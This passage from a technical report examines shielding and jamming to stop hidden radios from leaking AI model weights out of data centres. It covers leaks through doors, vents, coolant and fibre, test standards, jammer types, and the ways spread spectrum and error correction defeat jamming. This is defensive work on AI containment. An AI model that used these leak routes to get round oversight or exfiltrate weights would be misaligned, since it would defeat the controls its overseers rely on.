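| Silver-coated glass, 50–200 ohms | 6–14 dB, calculated | Little change | Loses some light; needs good contact all round the edge |

MIRI expects fabrication to cost more than the steel, so the price of the metal is a poor guide to the price of a shielded room. Foil can reduce labour costs. Holland Shielding Systems' *Amucor faraday cage leaflet* describes using local workers to line an existing room with overlapping foil, and claims up to 80 to 100 dB of shielding depending on the doors, vents, filters and windows. This is a seller's figure, and those conditions are more important than the number. *MIL-HDBK-419A* recommends mesh only where a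 very cheap, low-performance structure is acceptable, and considers continuously welded steel sheet the most efficient practical shield.

Ordinary building materials are a poor substitute for metal. The handbook rates the shielding of plain concrete as very low and that of brick as probably about the same. Adding carbon to concrete can raise its shielding to about 30 dB between 1 and 10 GHz, although the handbook describes its data on building materials as sketchy. Steel reinforcing bars help somewhat at low frequencies if builders weld every joint, but a Wi-Fi signal with a wavelength of 12.5 centimetres passes easily through a grid with bars 35 centimetres apart.

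### Why real enclosures stop near 100 dB

The measured attenuation of solid metal is far below what theory predicts. At 3 MHz, the handbook's figures for iron imply that a sheet 0.11 millimetres thick should weaken a signal by more than 300 dB, but the steel sheet of that thickness weakened it by 99 to 105 dB. Either the instruments could not detect a weaker signal or the signal leaked around the sheet. Both problems are common at these levels.

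Complete rooms provide about the same level of shielding. MIRI reports tests in which enclosures designed to an NSA specification reduced signals by about 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz. NAVFAC explains that many metals could provide 100 dB of shielding if the box were seamless and had no openings. In practice, doors limit shielding the most, followed by seams, metal conductors that pass through the wall, and ducts.

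Measurements of commercial shielded rooms in *MIL-HDBK-419A* also suggest that the wall metal is not the main limit on shielding. One type, with a sheet-metal skin over a foam core, had shielding of 54 to 90 dB against magnetic fields at 15 kHz. This 36 dB difference, a factor of about 4,000 in power, is hard to attribute to walls made of the same sheet throughout.

A room that weakens signals by 100 dB would limit the hidden 100-milliwatt transmitter in the earlier example to less than 1 kbit/s, with 14 dB to spare, if the receiver used a plain aerial 100 metres away. The shielding would be 6 dB too weak if the receiver used a strong directional aerial at that distance, and 26 dB too weak if it used a plain aerial one metre away. In theory, doubling the thickness of the steel would add more than 1,200 dB of shielding at 800 MHz, but it would not reduce the leakage around the door.

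## Doors, vents, cables and cooling: where enclosures leak and how they are tested

A metal wall shields well only while the current a radio wave drives across its surface can flow freely. A crack forces the current to detour around its ends, which creates a voltage across the crack and makes it radiate on the far side much like an antenna. The size of the detour depends on the crack's length and hardly at all on its width.

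For a slot of length L, shorter than half a wavelength, engineers use a rule of thumb:

SE ≈ 20 log10(λ/2L)

where λ is the wavelength. At 2.4 GHz, a 1 cm slot leaves about 16 dB of shielding, and a slot of 6.25 cm, half a wavelength, leaves none. A crack 5 cm long and a tenth of a millimetre wide leaves 2 dB. A round hole with the same area would be 2.5 mm across and leave 28 dB. The same gap also gets worse as the frequency rises: the 1 cm slot leaves 25 dB at 800 MHz but less than 4 dB at 10 GHz.

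Taken literally, the rule would limit gaps in a room with 100 dB of shielding at 2.4 GHz to a thousandth of a millimetre in length. Real seams can have longer gaps because the rule assumes a thin sheet. Where two plates overlap, the gap is also deep, and a wave weakens as it passes through. Builders either weld the seam along its whole length or clamp it over a conductive gasket with closely spaced bolts.

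### Doors

A door 0.9 metres wide and 2.1 metres high has six metres of edge that cannot be welded shut. Most shielded doors have rows of springy metal fingers that press against the frame and divide this long gap into many short ones. If the fingers touch every centimetre and one breaks off, the slot at that point doubles to 2 cm and leaks four times as much power. Dirt, corrosion and paint can also break the contact, often without visible damage, so staff have to clean the contact surfaces and replace bent fingers.

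US guide specifications have asked for latches and hinges rated for at least 10,000 cycles. A door that staff open 50 times a day reaches that number in 200 days.

An open door provides almost no shielding. If each of those 50 openings lasts ten seconds, the door is open for about eight minutes a day. A hidden transmitter that sent 100 million bits per second only while the door was open could move the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples in 11 days. The usual solution is a small chamber with a shielded door at each end. The doors need an interlock so that they can't both be open at once.

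### Air vents

A narrow metal tube lets air through but blocks radio waves that are too long to travel along it. For a round, air-filled tube d millimetres across, the cutoff frequency is about 176/d GHz. Waves below this frequency fade as they enter the tube, and engineers call such a tube a waveguide below cutoff. Well below the cutoff, a tube of length L and diameter d takes off roughly

32 × L/d decibels

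A honeycomb vent is a panel of many such tubes. Cells 3 mm across have a cutoff of about 59 GHz, and at a depth of 12 mm each attenuates Wi-Fi signals by about 128 dB. Every cell leaks a little, so a common correction subtracts 10 log10(N) dB for N cells. One square metre of this honeycomb has about 128,000 cells, so the correction is 51 dB and the panel provides 77 dB of shielding. Making the cells 6 mm deeper would add another 64 dB and slightly increase air resistance. The weak points of a deep vent are therefore more likely to be the joint between its frame and the wall, and any non-conductive glue between the cells.

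A wire through a single cell ruins the vent's shielding, because the wire and the tube around it form a coaxial cable, which carries signals of any frequency, with no lower cutoff. Light also gets through an empty cell, because its frequency is far above the cell's cutoff.

MIRI's proposed design for groups of eight AI racks routes air, cables and water through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. The bends block light, and MIRI estimates that each one reduces ultrasound by 15 to 25 dB. It gives no figure for radio, and a metal duct wide enough to carry a radio wave can guide much of it round a corner. The design also includes honeycomb, which has to provide most of the reduction in radio signals.

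### Power cables and metal pipes

A cable that passes through an insulated hole in a metal wall picks up signals on one side and radiates them on the other, however well the wall blocks them. Operators therefore put a low-pass filter where the cable crosses the wall. Its capacitors divert high-frequency currents into the wall and its inductors impede them, while mains current at 50 or 60 Hz passes through. For a shielded building at the Giant Metrewave Radio Telescope (GMRT) in India, *Radio Frequency Shielding of a Multi-Storied Building at GMRT Observatory* (Raybole, Sureshkumar and colleagues, 2022) describes filters that attenuate signals by 100 dB between 150 kHz and 10 GHz.

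That specification doesn't guarantee any filtering below 150 kHz. If a filter passed everything up to that frequency, a signal 20 dB above the noise could carry about a million bits per second along the cable. Real filters start to work at lower frequencies, but MIRI says they must pass frequencies up to at least ten times the mains frequency to avoid wasting power. This is the source of the 10 to 67 kbit/s per cable mentioned earlier. MIRI proposes adding unpredictable noise to each cable and expects this to cut the capacity to tens of bits per second. At 50 bit/s per cable, the 64 cables of an eight-rack group would carry 3.2 kbit/s in total, which is within MIRI's limit.

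AI racks make filtering harder because they draw so much power, upwards of 100 kilowatts each for Nvidia's GB300 generation. A filter has to carry its share of the current without saturating the magnetic cores of its inductors, since a saturated inductor hardly filters at all. A test run without current flowing through the filter would miss this saturation.

Metal pipes conduct signals too, but they carry no power, so a builder can connect them directly to the wall. The connection should go all the way around the pipe, because a single earthing wire resists high-frequency current and leaves most of the gap between pipe and wall open. Raybole and colleagues welded each pipe around its circumference and put an insulating section in the water pipes outside the shield. MIRI recommends breaking any metal contact between the racks and the enclosure.

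### Coolant

Radio waves can also travel through pipes. Raybole and colleagues use the rule that a water pipe's length inside the room should be more than seven times its diameter. An air-filled pipe of that length weakens waves below its cutoff frequency by more than 220 dB. Water changes this calculation because radio waves travel through it at about a ninth of their speed in air, which lowers the cutoff frequency by the same factor.

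Eight AI racks at 100 kilowatts each produce 800 kilowatts of heat. If water carries all of it away and warms by 10 °C, the flow is 19 litres per second, which at a moderate speed needs a pipe about 11 centimetres across. The pipe would block waves below 1.6 GHz if it held air, but water lowers that cutoff to about 180 MHz. Half a metre of water at room temperature also weakens radio waves by roughly 100 dB at 2.4 GHz, but by only a decibel or two at 240 MHz. The operator can restore the higher cutoff by dividing the flow among many narrow metal tubes, but this requires stronger pumps.

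Electrical signals and sound can also travel along a coolant line. MIRI estimates that an electrical signal could carry hundreds of kilobits per second through even high-purity water, and sound could carry more. It proposes a transparent plastic tank inside the enclosure in which the water falls through open air. The gap interrupts the sound, the clear walls would reveal a cable hidden in the pipe, and earthing the water in the tank removes the electrical signal. The tank is cheap, but falling water loses its pressure and takes up air, so an operator would have to pump it again and would probably want to keep it separate from the coolant that reaches the chips.

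### Optical fibre

Glass does not conduct electricity, so an optical fibre can pass through a narrow metal tube without weakening the shield, as long as its cable contains no metal armour or strengthening wire. This makes fibre the best way to limit radio leakage when moving data through the wall.

Optical fibre is also an excellent covert channel. MIRI warns that compromised hardware could add hidden data to the permitted light, for instance at a wavelength the monitors do not record. An extra fibre, less than a millimetre thick, could also run inside almost any solid object that crosses the wall.

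MIRI's strictest defence lets none of the owner's light leave the enclosure. Equipment that the defender controls converts that light to an electrical signal at the wall and generates new light from the signal, which discards any extra wavelengths. Messages hidden in the permitted data would still get through, so someone still has to examine the traffic. For a group of racks that only runs finished models, MIRI expects a handful of transceivers to be enough, at hundreds of dollars each. Training needs hundreds of faster links per group, and MIRI puts the cost at a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers.

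### A shielded computing centre in Western Australia

The nearest existing equivalent to a shielded AI data centre serves a radio telescope. The Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO) is building an array of 131,072 aerials in the Western Australian outback. The computers that process the aerials' signals have to be nearby, and without shielding, the computers' emissions would drown out the faint signals from space. SKAO's magazine, *Contact* (2026), describes the building that houses the computers, Ngurra-Maga, which opened this year. It covers 1,500 square metres and has space for 140 racks drawing about 1.2 megawatts.

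The racks stand in a shielded room inside a shielded building, and SKAO rates each layer at 80 dB. CSIRO, the national science agency that led the design, explains in *Australia designs local infrastructure for world's largest telescope* (2019) that the supporting plant sits between the two shields. The outer shield contains radio noise from equipment such as power supplies, while the inner one protects the computers from it. The designers had already tried this arrangement in a smaller control building at the same site. Abeywickrema, Allen and colleagues (2013) reported that the building had inner and outer shielded chambers and that chilled water entered through radio-filtered pipes.

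Ngurra-Maga has most of the openings an AI facility would need. Staff enter through a two-door lock. The inner door will not open until the outer one has closed, according to *How the SKA is turning a $3 billion build into a window* by RLB, the project's cost consultants. Power comes in through filters. Air, chilled water and 86,000 optical fibres pass through metal tubes below cutoff, with honeycomb for the larger air openings. An earlier issue of SKAO's *Contact* (2026) says the toilets are outside the shield so no sewer pipe has to cross it.

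Schinckel (2025) reported in *SKA-Low construction update* that the contractor was assembling the building from 21 prefabricated modules, each more than twice the size of a shipping container. RLB credits prefabrication with containing labour costs and reducing the risk of poor workmanship at a site 800 kilometres from Perth. The joints between modules still need welding on site, but the rest can be welded in a factory, where quality is easier to control.

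On paper the two layers add up to 160 dB, which would exceed the 126 dB needed against a planted 100-milliwatt Wi-Fi transmitter with a receiver one metre away. However, SKAO does not state the frequencies at which its 80 dB applies. It sized the tubes so that any leakage falls outside the observing ranges of the telescopes on the site, and a spy could choose to transmit on those frequencies. The building's operator also wants the shield to work, unlike the data centre owner in MIRI's treaty scenario.

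Ngurra-Maga is therefore good evidence that 140 working racks can run inside two welded shields, but weaker evidence that AI racks could. Its 1.2 megawatts come to less than 9 kilowatts per rack, under a tenth of what a current AI rack draws, so the tubes, filters and vents would all have to be much larger or more numerous.

### A rack, a group of racks or a building

Small boxes can be very well shielded when little has to pass through them. *EMI shielded module for Parkes cryoPAF* (Roush, 2022) describes a 41-centimetre electronics box for an Australian radio telescope, with gaskets rated at 100 dB. The design limits the electrical connections to power and slow internal communications, and each has a filter that reduces unwanted signals by 75 dB. But the box gives off only 130 watts of heat.

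Door seals matter more than the amount of metal when choosing between a separate box for each AI rack and one shared enclosure. Eight separate boxes would need about 70 square metres of metal, assuming each is 0.6 metres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres high, while MIRI's single enclosure for eight racks needs 68. With a front and a back door on each rack, the separate boxes would have about 90 metres of door seal to maintain, compared with 12 metres for a shared room with a two-door lock. Every network link between separately boxed racks would also have to cross two shields.

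Separate boxes protect against a receiver in the next rack, which matters where several companies share a hall, and they stop racks from secretly exchanging data with each other. MIRI's compromise is a shared enclosure with metal sheets between the racks. A shielded building is the easiest to work in because technicians can repair a server without opening the shield, but the shield does not separate the servers from a phone or recorder that someone carries inside.

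| What the shield surrounds | Main advantage | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rack | Blocks receivers in neighbouring racks | Many door seals; every network link crosses the shield | Metal costs about the same as for a shared box; doors and filters cost more |
| Eight racks | Few doors; fast links stay inside | Racks inside can signal to each other unless metal separates them | $35,000–150,000 in parts (MIRI's estimate, with jamming and monitoring) |
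| Whole building | Staff can work inside the shield | Does not stop a receiver inside the building | About $0.8 million for the GMRT building, including ordinary construction |

MIRI estimates that shielding would cost between 0.1% and 0.5% of the price of the racks, assuming mass production for AI clusters worldwide. A first customer would probably pay more, because power filters, the largest uncertainty in the estimate, are now mostly made to order by hand. The estimate is also for less than 100 dB of shielding. MIRI considers that level difficult to reach around racks with so much power, airflow and fibre, and relies on jamming to make up the difference.

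The GMRT building was cheap for its size, at about $540 per square metre for 1,479 square metres of floor space, including a 200-seat auditorium. Its outer shield is stainless steel mesh with 6 mm openings, and each of four laboratories has a second shield of finer copper mesh. Raybole and colleagues measured more than 49 dB of shielding up to 2 GHz. This would be ample against the weak stray emissions in the earlier example, but 37 dB too little to stop a planted transmitter from reaching a receiver 100 metres away. The measurements also end just below the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band, where mesh shields less well.

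A welded room is a more conservative choice than mesh for a group of racks, and it is an established product. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011), a guide specification that the US military keeps up to date, covers rooms under 50 square metres.

### What the test standards cover

A shielding test needs a method and a pass mark, which usually come from different documents. The common method is IEEE 299, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The tester places a transmitting and a receiving aerial a set distance apart in the open and measures the signal, then measures it again with the enclosure's wall between them. The standard covers 9 kHz to 18 GHz and allows extensions down to 50 Hz and up to 100 GHz (IEEE, 2006).

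A widely used standard is NSA 94-106, the *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which replaced a 1964 version. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* describes its main requirement as 100 dB of shielding at 10 GHz, along with requirements for low-frequency electric and magnetic fields. Meeting the standard requires metal on all six sides, a high-performance door, filters and careful treatment of every opening. Filters alone do little for the overall shielding, according to In Compliance.

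Buyers sometimes confuse this specification with ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The radio barrier in those rules is much more modest. In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* describes foil between layers of plasterboard that extends only six to eight inches onto the floor and ceiling. Such rooms often get the rest of their protection from their distance to the edge of the site, and a shared data centre cannot offer that distance. A manufacturer's test of the foil doesn't show how well the finished room blocks radio signals, because it measures a flat sample without a door or a floor joint.

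A room can meet the NSA specification and still block low-frequency magnetic fields by much less than 100 dB. ETS-Lindgren's *Shielding Model Series 81 Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosure* (2026), a datasheet for a product sold for NSA 94-106 rooms, lists 100 to 110 dB at radio frequencies. Against magnetic fields, it lists 100 dB at 100 kHz, 56 dB at 14 kHz and only 20 dB at 1 kHz. These are the seller's own figures, but they follow the pattern theory predicts for metal walls.

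Tests at a few fixed frequencies can also miss a leak. The 1964 specification called for radio-wave tests at 100 MHz, 400 MHz, 1 GHz and 10 GHz, none of them in the range Wi-Fi uses. A slot 6 cm long leaks strongly near 2.4 GHz and far less at 100 MHz. The aerial's position also matters because waves reflect inside a metal room and the signal can change by tens of decibels over a short distance. A careful tester sweeps the frequencies of concern and moves the aerial along every door edge and seam.

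A rack 0.6 metres wide and 2.2 metres high falls outside both IEEE test standards for shielded enclosures. IEEE 299 applies only to enclosures that measure at least two metres in every dimension, and its companion, which the IEEE now lists as inactive, covers only those with all dimensions between 0.1 and 2 metres. This gap matters because *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes shielding individual racks to NSA 94-106. A buyer of such a rack would need to agree a test method with the supplier before ordering.

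The timing of a test affects the result as much as the method. Builders normally run the acceptance test with the doors closed and the filters under load, ideally before wall panels hide the metal and make repairs difficult. SKAO planned a final shielding test before its contractor handed over Ngurra-Maga. A pass at that stage covers new seals and the openings that existed on the day, but not a cable that someone adds a year later. A radio test also does not detect sound in a pipe or extra light in a fibre.

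Retests can be much simpler than the acceptance test. MIRI suggests that an inspector switch on a transmitter inside the enclosure and measure what leaks out, a check quick enough to cover most of the rack groups in a data centre. Putting the transmitter inside also keeps the servers' own radio noise from swamping the receiver. A yearly schedule would be too slow for the busy door described above. Retesting after a set number of door openings, and after every repair or new cable, would catch more of the faults that matter.

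## How a jammer disrupts a radio link, and when it fails

A jammer interferes with the receiver, not the transmitter, so it works only if enough noise reaches the receiver. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from a textbook on electronic warfare, uses the example of a drone that sends data to a ground station. A jammer can break that link only if its noise reaches the ground station. If both ends send and receive, both need to be jammed.

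This makes commands coming into a data centre easier to jam than data going out. The receiver for incoming commands is inside the building, where the defender can put a jammer a few metres away, while the receiver for outgoing data is outside, often in a place the defender does not know.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Engineers measure jamming by the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S), the jammer's power divided by the wanted signal's power, both measured at the receiver. In decibels, the division becomes a subtraction. In an example from JED (2022), a trade journal on electronic warfare, the jamming arrives at −100 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) and the signal at −110 dBm, so J/S is 10 dB.

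Both powers come from the Friis equation, which gives the power that a receiver picks up from a transmitter across open space:

received power = P × G × Gr × (λ / 4πR)²

P is the transmitter's power, R is the distance and λ is the wavelength. G and Gr are the antenna gains of the transmitter and receiver, meaning how much better each aerial works in the other's direction than one that treats all directions alike. Writing the equation once for the jammer (J) and once for the wanted transmitter (T), then dividing the first by the second, cancels the wavelength. The receiver's gain also cancels if its aerial picks up both equally well, which leaves

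J/S = (PJ × GJ) / (PT × GT) × (RT / RJ)²

*Objective 3.10*, a course text on electromagnetic warfare, derives the same formula in inverted form, as a signal-to-noise ratio. It notes that the jammer's operator controls only three of these quantities: the jammer's power, its antenna gain and its distance from the receiver. Halving that distance has the same effect as quadrupling the power.

### A one-watt jammer against a hidden transmitter

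Suppose a hidden 100-milliwatt transmitter is 100 metres from its receiver, a 1-watt jammer is 20 metres from that receiver, and all the aerials are alike. The jammer has ten times the power and a fifth of the distance, so

J/S = 10 × 5² = 250, or 24 dB

At 2.4 GHz, in a 20 MHz channel with only thermal noise, this link would have a capacity of about 270 million bits per second before the jammer came on. If the jamming fills the channel with noise, the SNR falls to 1/250 and the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives

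C = 20,000,000 × log2(1 + 1/250), or about 115,000 bits per second

The jammer has removed more than 99.9% of the capacity. An ordinary Wi-Fi connection would drop, because even its slowest settings need a signal somewhat stronger than the noise. But a slow link designed to work in noise may still work, and at 115 kbit/s it would send the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples in 56 days, or a page of text in a fifth of a second.

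An exercise in *Objective 3.10* shows how much a link's survival under jamming depends on the receiver's design. A missile site receives data from a transmitter 80 kilometres away and needs a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of at least 0.06. When an aircraft jams the site from 75 kilometres away, the SNR is 0.066 and the link survives. From 50 kilometres, the SNR is 0.029 and the link fails. Moving the jammer closer reduces the link's theoretical capacity by only about 55%, so a radio that could slow down to 40% of its usual rate would keep working.

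Cutting the 20 MHz link to 1 kbit/s requires raising J/S to about 45 dB. That takes either a 115-watt jammer 20 metres from the receiver or the 1-watt jammer less than two metres from it. The table shows how the result changes with the layout.

| Change to the example | J/S | Capacity | Time to move 70 billion one-byte weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 dB | 115 kbit/s | 56 days |
| Jammer next to the transmitter, 100 m from the receiver | 10 dB | 2.8 Mbit/s | 2.4 days |
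| Receiver 20 m from the transmitter and 100 m from the jammer | −4 dB | 36 Mbit/s | 4 hours |
| Receiver's aerial picks up the jammer 20 dB less well than the signal | 4 dB | 9.7 Mbit/s | 16 hours |
| Jammer spreads its 1 watt over 1 GHz | 7 dB | 5.3 Mbit/s | 30 hours |
| 115-watt jammer | 45 dB | 1 kbit/s | 18 years |

Incoming commands are easier to jam. If someone 100 metres away sends commands at 100 milliwatts to a receiver hidden in a rack, and a 1-watt jammer is two metres from that rack, J/S is 44 dB and the capacity is about 1,150 bits per second. The same jammer leaves the outgoing link with 2.8 Mbit/s. Ordinary Wi-Fi and phone links need replies to keep working, so blocking incoming signals breaks them in both directions. It would not affect a link built to transmit without replies.

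Satellite links have the same imbalance. If a satellite 550 kilometres up radiates the equivalent of 10 kilowatts towards the ground, a 1-watt jammer 20 metres from the receiving dish produces a signal 49 dB stronger than the satellite's, before accounting for the dish's greater sensitivity to signals from above. In the other direction, the receiver is in orbit, equally far from the jammer and the transmitter. If the hidden terminal has 100 milliwatts and an aerial with 30 dB of gain pointed at the satellite, the signal from a 1-watt jammer with a plain aerial is 20 dB weaker than the terminal's, so metal overhead is a much better defence against such a link than jamming.

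These figures all assume open space. Walls, racks and reflections can change the received power of either the signal or the jammer by tens of decibels. Most measurements from real buildings come from prisons, which have made serious attempts at jamming.

### Types of jammer and their costs

The simplest jammer constantly sends noise across every frequency the target might use, which engineers call barrage jamming. *A Communications Jamming Taxonomy*, by Lichtman, Poston and colleagues, cites a 1983 analysis which found that a jammer with no knowledge of the signal can do no better. A defender facing an unknown transmitter is in that position. Barrage jamming takes a lot of power because most of it goes into frequencies that nobody is using. In the example above, a defender who knows only that the signal is somewhere in a 1 GHz band needs 50 watts to match what 1 watt does in a known 20 MHz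 channel.

Jamming only part of the channel can save power against a signal that uses a single carrier. It makes little sense against Wi-Fi or 4G, which divide their data among many narrow subcarriers. Lichtman and colleagues note that strong error correction could rebuild the data from the subcarriers left unjammed.

A single-frequency jammer puts all its power into one tone. It is cheap, but a receiver can filter the tone out. If the filter removes 100 kHz from a 20 MHz channel, the link loses about 0.5% of its bandwidth. The tone does more damage if it is strong enough to overload the receiver's input. Lichtman and colleagues describe a related method that uses very strong pulses for perhaps 2% of the time, so that the receiver's automatic gain control keeps adjusting to the wrong level. Both methods require a jammer that is powerful or close to the receiver.

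A sweeping jammer moves a tone or a narrow band of noise back and forth across the spectrum. If the 1-watt jammer covers 20 MHz at a time and sweeps over 1 GHz, each channel gets the full J/S of 24 dB but only for 2% of the time. That may be enough to disrupt a phone, which has to stay synchronized with its base station. A sender who repeats or encodes the data so that it survives short gaps loses little more than that 2% of transmission time.

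A reactive jammer listens first and transmits only when it detects a signal. This saves power, disturbs other users less and lets the jammer follow a signal that changes frequency. The jammer needs a receiver as well as a transmitter. Bluetooth changes frequency 1,600 times a second, so the jammer has 625 microseconds to find and jam each new channel. Whatever the sender transmits before the jammer reacts gets through.

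The bigger drawback for containment is that a reactive jammer responds only to signals it can detect. A hidden transmitter that spreads its power thinly enough may never trigger it. Reactive jamming therefore works better against phones and standard Wi-Fi devices, which aren't designed to avoid detection.

Protocol-aware jammers need the least energy to disrupt a link. Published wireless standards specify the timing and frequency of the control signals that maintain a link, and these signals take up much less time and bandwidth than the data. Lichtman and colleagues report that interfering with the known reference signals in one common type of transmission took about a tenth of the energy otherwise needed for a similar effect. Jamming one control channel in 4G took about 20 dB less energy than barrage jamming, a factor of 100. The 5G standard no longer has that channel, so that figure does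 not apply to newer phones.

Wi-Fi has similar weak points. Gupta, Yeh and Knightly found in *Stealthy Off-Target Coupled-Control-Plane Jamming* that a jammer could deny service while using very little airtime by interfering with the control messages that let recent Wi-Fi equipment aim its signals at particular users. *OFDM-based JCAS under Attack* (2025) examines Wi-Fi sensing, which detects people and objects from the way they disturb radio signals. The paper argues that adding sensing to a system designed for communication left openings for jamming and false targets. A jammer in a server hall could therefore blind the hall's own Wi-Fi motion sensors.

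A protocol-aware jammer works only while the target follows the protocol. It could stop a forgotten Wi-Fi card or an employee's phone with few resources, but a purpose-built link may have none of the control signals the jammer interferes with. Jammers that learn from experience do not solve this, because they need feedback on whether the last attempt worked. Lichtman and colleagues note that a jammer may lack this feedback. It will not get any from a hidden receiver.

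In principle, a jammer could also cancel the signal at the receiver by sending its exact inverse. This would require precise knowledge of the signal and of every radio path involved, and Lichtman and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice.

### Managed access

Managed access blocks unapproved phones without sending noise. The operator installs a small cellular base station whose signal is stronger inside the building than the public networks' signals, so phones connect to it automatically. The system checks each phone's identity, lets approved phones and emergency calls through, and blocks the rest.

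This is far more selective than jamming, and it gives the operator a record of which devices tried to connect. The base station would also capture a cellular modem that someone had left on a server's management network. But it has to cover every network, frequency band and cellular generation that a phone in the building might use. If a public signal is stronger in one corner of the building, phones there can connect to it as usual.

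Managed access also depends on the device behaving like a phone. It has no effect on Wi-Fi, Zigbee, satellite terminals or a purpose-built transmitter, and someone could alter a modem's software to ignore the controlled base station. It can manage staff phones and careless installations, but stopping a deliberately hidden radio requires other defences.

### What helps the sender

The main protection against jamming is to spread a slow message over a wide band. In one version, direct-sequence spread spectrum, the sender multiplies each bit by a fast, random-looking code, which makes the signal resemble faint noise across the whole band. The receiver multiplies what it picks up by the same code to gather the wanted signal back into a narrow band. The jamming does not match the code, so it stays spread out and the receiver can filter out most of it.

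The advantage equals the ratio of the two bandwidths. At 8,000 bits per second in a 20 MHz channel, it is roughly 2,500, or 34 dB. The signal is then 10 dB above the noise despite the 24 dB of jamming in the example, which is enough for a fairly simple receiver. A practical link might carry between 8 kbit/s and the theoretical 115 kbit/s, depending on its error correction. At the lower rate, sending the 70-billion-parameter model takes about two years. The jammer in the example is therefore a much better defence against theft of the weights than the capacity formula implies.

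Frequency hopping has a similar effect because it moves a narrow signal from one frequency to another. Bluetooth uses 79 channels, so noise on one of them spoils about 1.3% of the hops. According to *Objective 3.10*, the US military's SINCGARS radio hops more than 100 times a second between 30 and 88 MHz. The jammer has to fill that whole range with noise or keep up with each hop.

Error-correcting codes add redundant data to a message so that a receiver can reconstruct it from a damaged copy. They matter most when the jamming is weak or intermittent. *Friendly Channel-Oblivious Jamming with Error*, a paper on using jamming to keep messages secret, names error correction as one of the two main difficulties with this method, because a weak jammer typically cannot cause enough errors to ruin a whole packet.

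A receiver can also separate signals by direction. A dish or other directional aerial picks up less from a jammer off to one side, and a receiver with several aerials can combine their outputs so that the jamming largely cancels out. Pirayesh, Kheirkhah Sangdeh and colleagues built a receiver of this second kind for a version of Wi-Fi that connects vehicles. It locks on to the wanted signal and recovers the data despite strong, constant jamming. All these methods work best when the jammer and the transmitter are well apart, so the defender has a reason to put the jammer close to the transmitter.

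### Protective jamming of medical implants

Most of what engineers know about jamming as a defence comes from research on "friendly" jamming, in which the jammer protects a device from eavesdroppers or unwanted commands. The best-known design is a shield for pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. These implants use radio to send data to doctors and receive new settings, and earlier research had shown that outsiders could read the data or trigger an electric shock. Adding encryption to devices already inside patients would often require surgery. *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* (Gollakota, Hassanieh and colleagues, 2011) instead proposes a separate device, worn like a necklace, that jams the implant's radio and passes messages to authorised doctors over an encrypted link.

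The shield has to pick up the implant's signal through its own jamming noise. It has two antennas side by side. One transmits random noise, and the other receives while also transmitting a calculated "antidote" signal that cancels the noise only at the receiving antenna. In tests, this reduced the jamming the shield itself received by about 32 dB on average.

The shield also uses its jamming power efficiently. The implants that the team tested replied between 2.8 and 3.7 milliseconds after a command, so the shield could time its jamming to the replies. It concentrated its noise around the two frequencies that the implants used for ones and zeros. An eavesdropper could have filtered out most of the noise if it had been spread evenly over the 300 kHz channel.

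Gollakota and colleagues tested the shield on two commercial heart devices placed between layers of bacon and minced beef to imitate a human body. With the jamming 20 dB stronger than the implant's signal, eavesdroppers at every location, even 20 centimetres away, got nearly 50% of the bits wrong, which is no better than guessing. The shield itself lost only about 0.2% of the packets.

Blocking commands to the implant was harder. The shield blocked every command from an attacker transmitting at the same power as the shield, even at 20 centimetres. An attacker with 100 times the shield's power could still change the implant's settings from up to 5 metres away with a clear line of sight, compared with 27 metres when the shield was off. The shield raised an alarm whenever such a command succeeded. Blocking signals sent into a data centre poses the same problem, because the defender has the advantage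 of being closer to the receiver but an outsider with enough power can overcome it.

The eavesdropping result is harder to apply to a transmitter hidden in a server, because that transmitter would cooperate with the hostile receiver. The implant had a fixed data rate and format and did nothing to help the eavesdropper. In a 300 kHz channel with the signal 20 dB below the noise, Shannon's formula still allows about 4,300 bits per second, and a sender who knew about the jamming could lower the data rate to use some of that capacity. The 50% error rate is strong evidence that jamming can hide an ordinary device's messages, but it provides little evidence about a link whose two ends work together.

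The protection had a gap even against ordinary devices. Gollakota and colleagues had argued that directional or multiple aerials could not separate the implant's signal from that of a shield much less than half a wavelength away (about 37 centimetres at the frequency they used). Tippenhauer, Malisa and colleagues (2013), in *On Limitations of Friendly Jamming for Confidentiality*, showed that an attacker with two aerials could sometimes separate the signals at close range. The attacker places both aerials at the same distance from the jammer, so that the noise arrives identically at each, and subtracts one recording from the other. This cancels the noise but leaves part of the data signal, which comes from a slightly different place and so travels different distances to the two aerials.

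The difference can be small. In one example from Noh's seminar slides on the paper, the device and the jammer are 15 centimetres apart and the attacker's aerials are one metre away. The data signal travels 6.7 centimetres further to one aerial than to the other, about a tenth of a wavelength. The researchers also tested the attack with real radios, including through beef and bacon. Noh treats an error rate of 20% as a breach of confidentiality, since the attacker has 80% of the bits right. At that error rate, a sender cooperating with the receiver could use good error correction to get data through without errors at more than a quarter of the original rate.

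Noh lists two remedies. One is to put the jammer much closer to the device than half a wavelength, which at 2.4 GHz means well under 6 centimetres. This is impractical when the defender does not know which server contains the transmitter. The other is to use several jammers with independent noise. Each adds another unknown for the attacker to remove, so in simple conditions the attacker needs at least one more aerial than there are jammers. Multiple jammers also cover an area better. In a theoretical study, *Wireless Secrecy Regions with Friendly Jamming*, Vilela, Bloch and colleagues found that a single jammer cannot maximise both the area it protects and its efficiency.

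Later researchers extended the idea and found more weaknesses. Berger, Gringoli and colleagues, in *Friendly Jamming on Access Points*, programmed consumer Wi-Fi access points to jam unauthorised traffic, so a building would not need separate jamming hardware. *Friendly Channel-Oblivious Jamming with Error* proposed switching rapidly between several jamming patterns that all leave the intended receiver undisturbed. But Zhang, Hu and Hancke (2019), in *Correlation-Based Search against Friendly Jamming Data Exchange Schemes*, found that in systems where the recipient jams the channel while the other party sends, a single eavesdropper could recover large parts of the messages.

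### A jammer inside a metal enclosure

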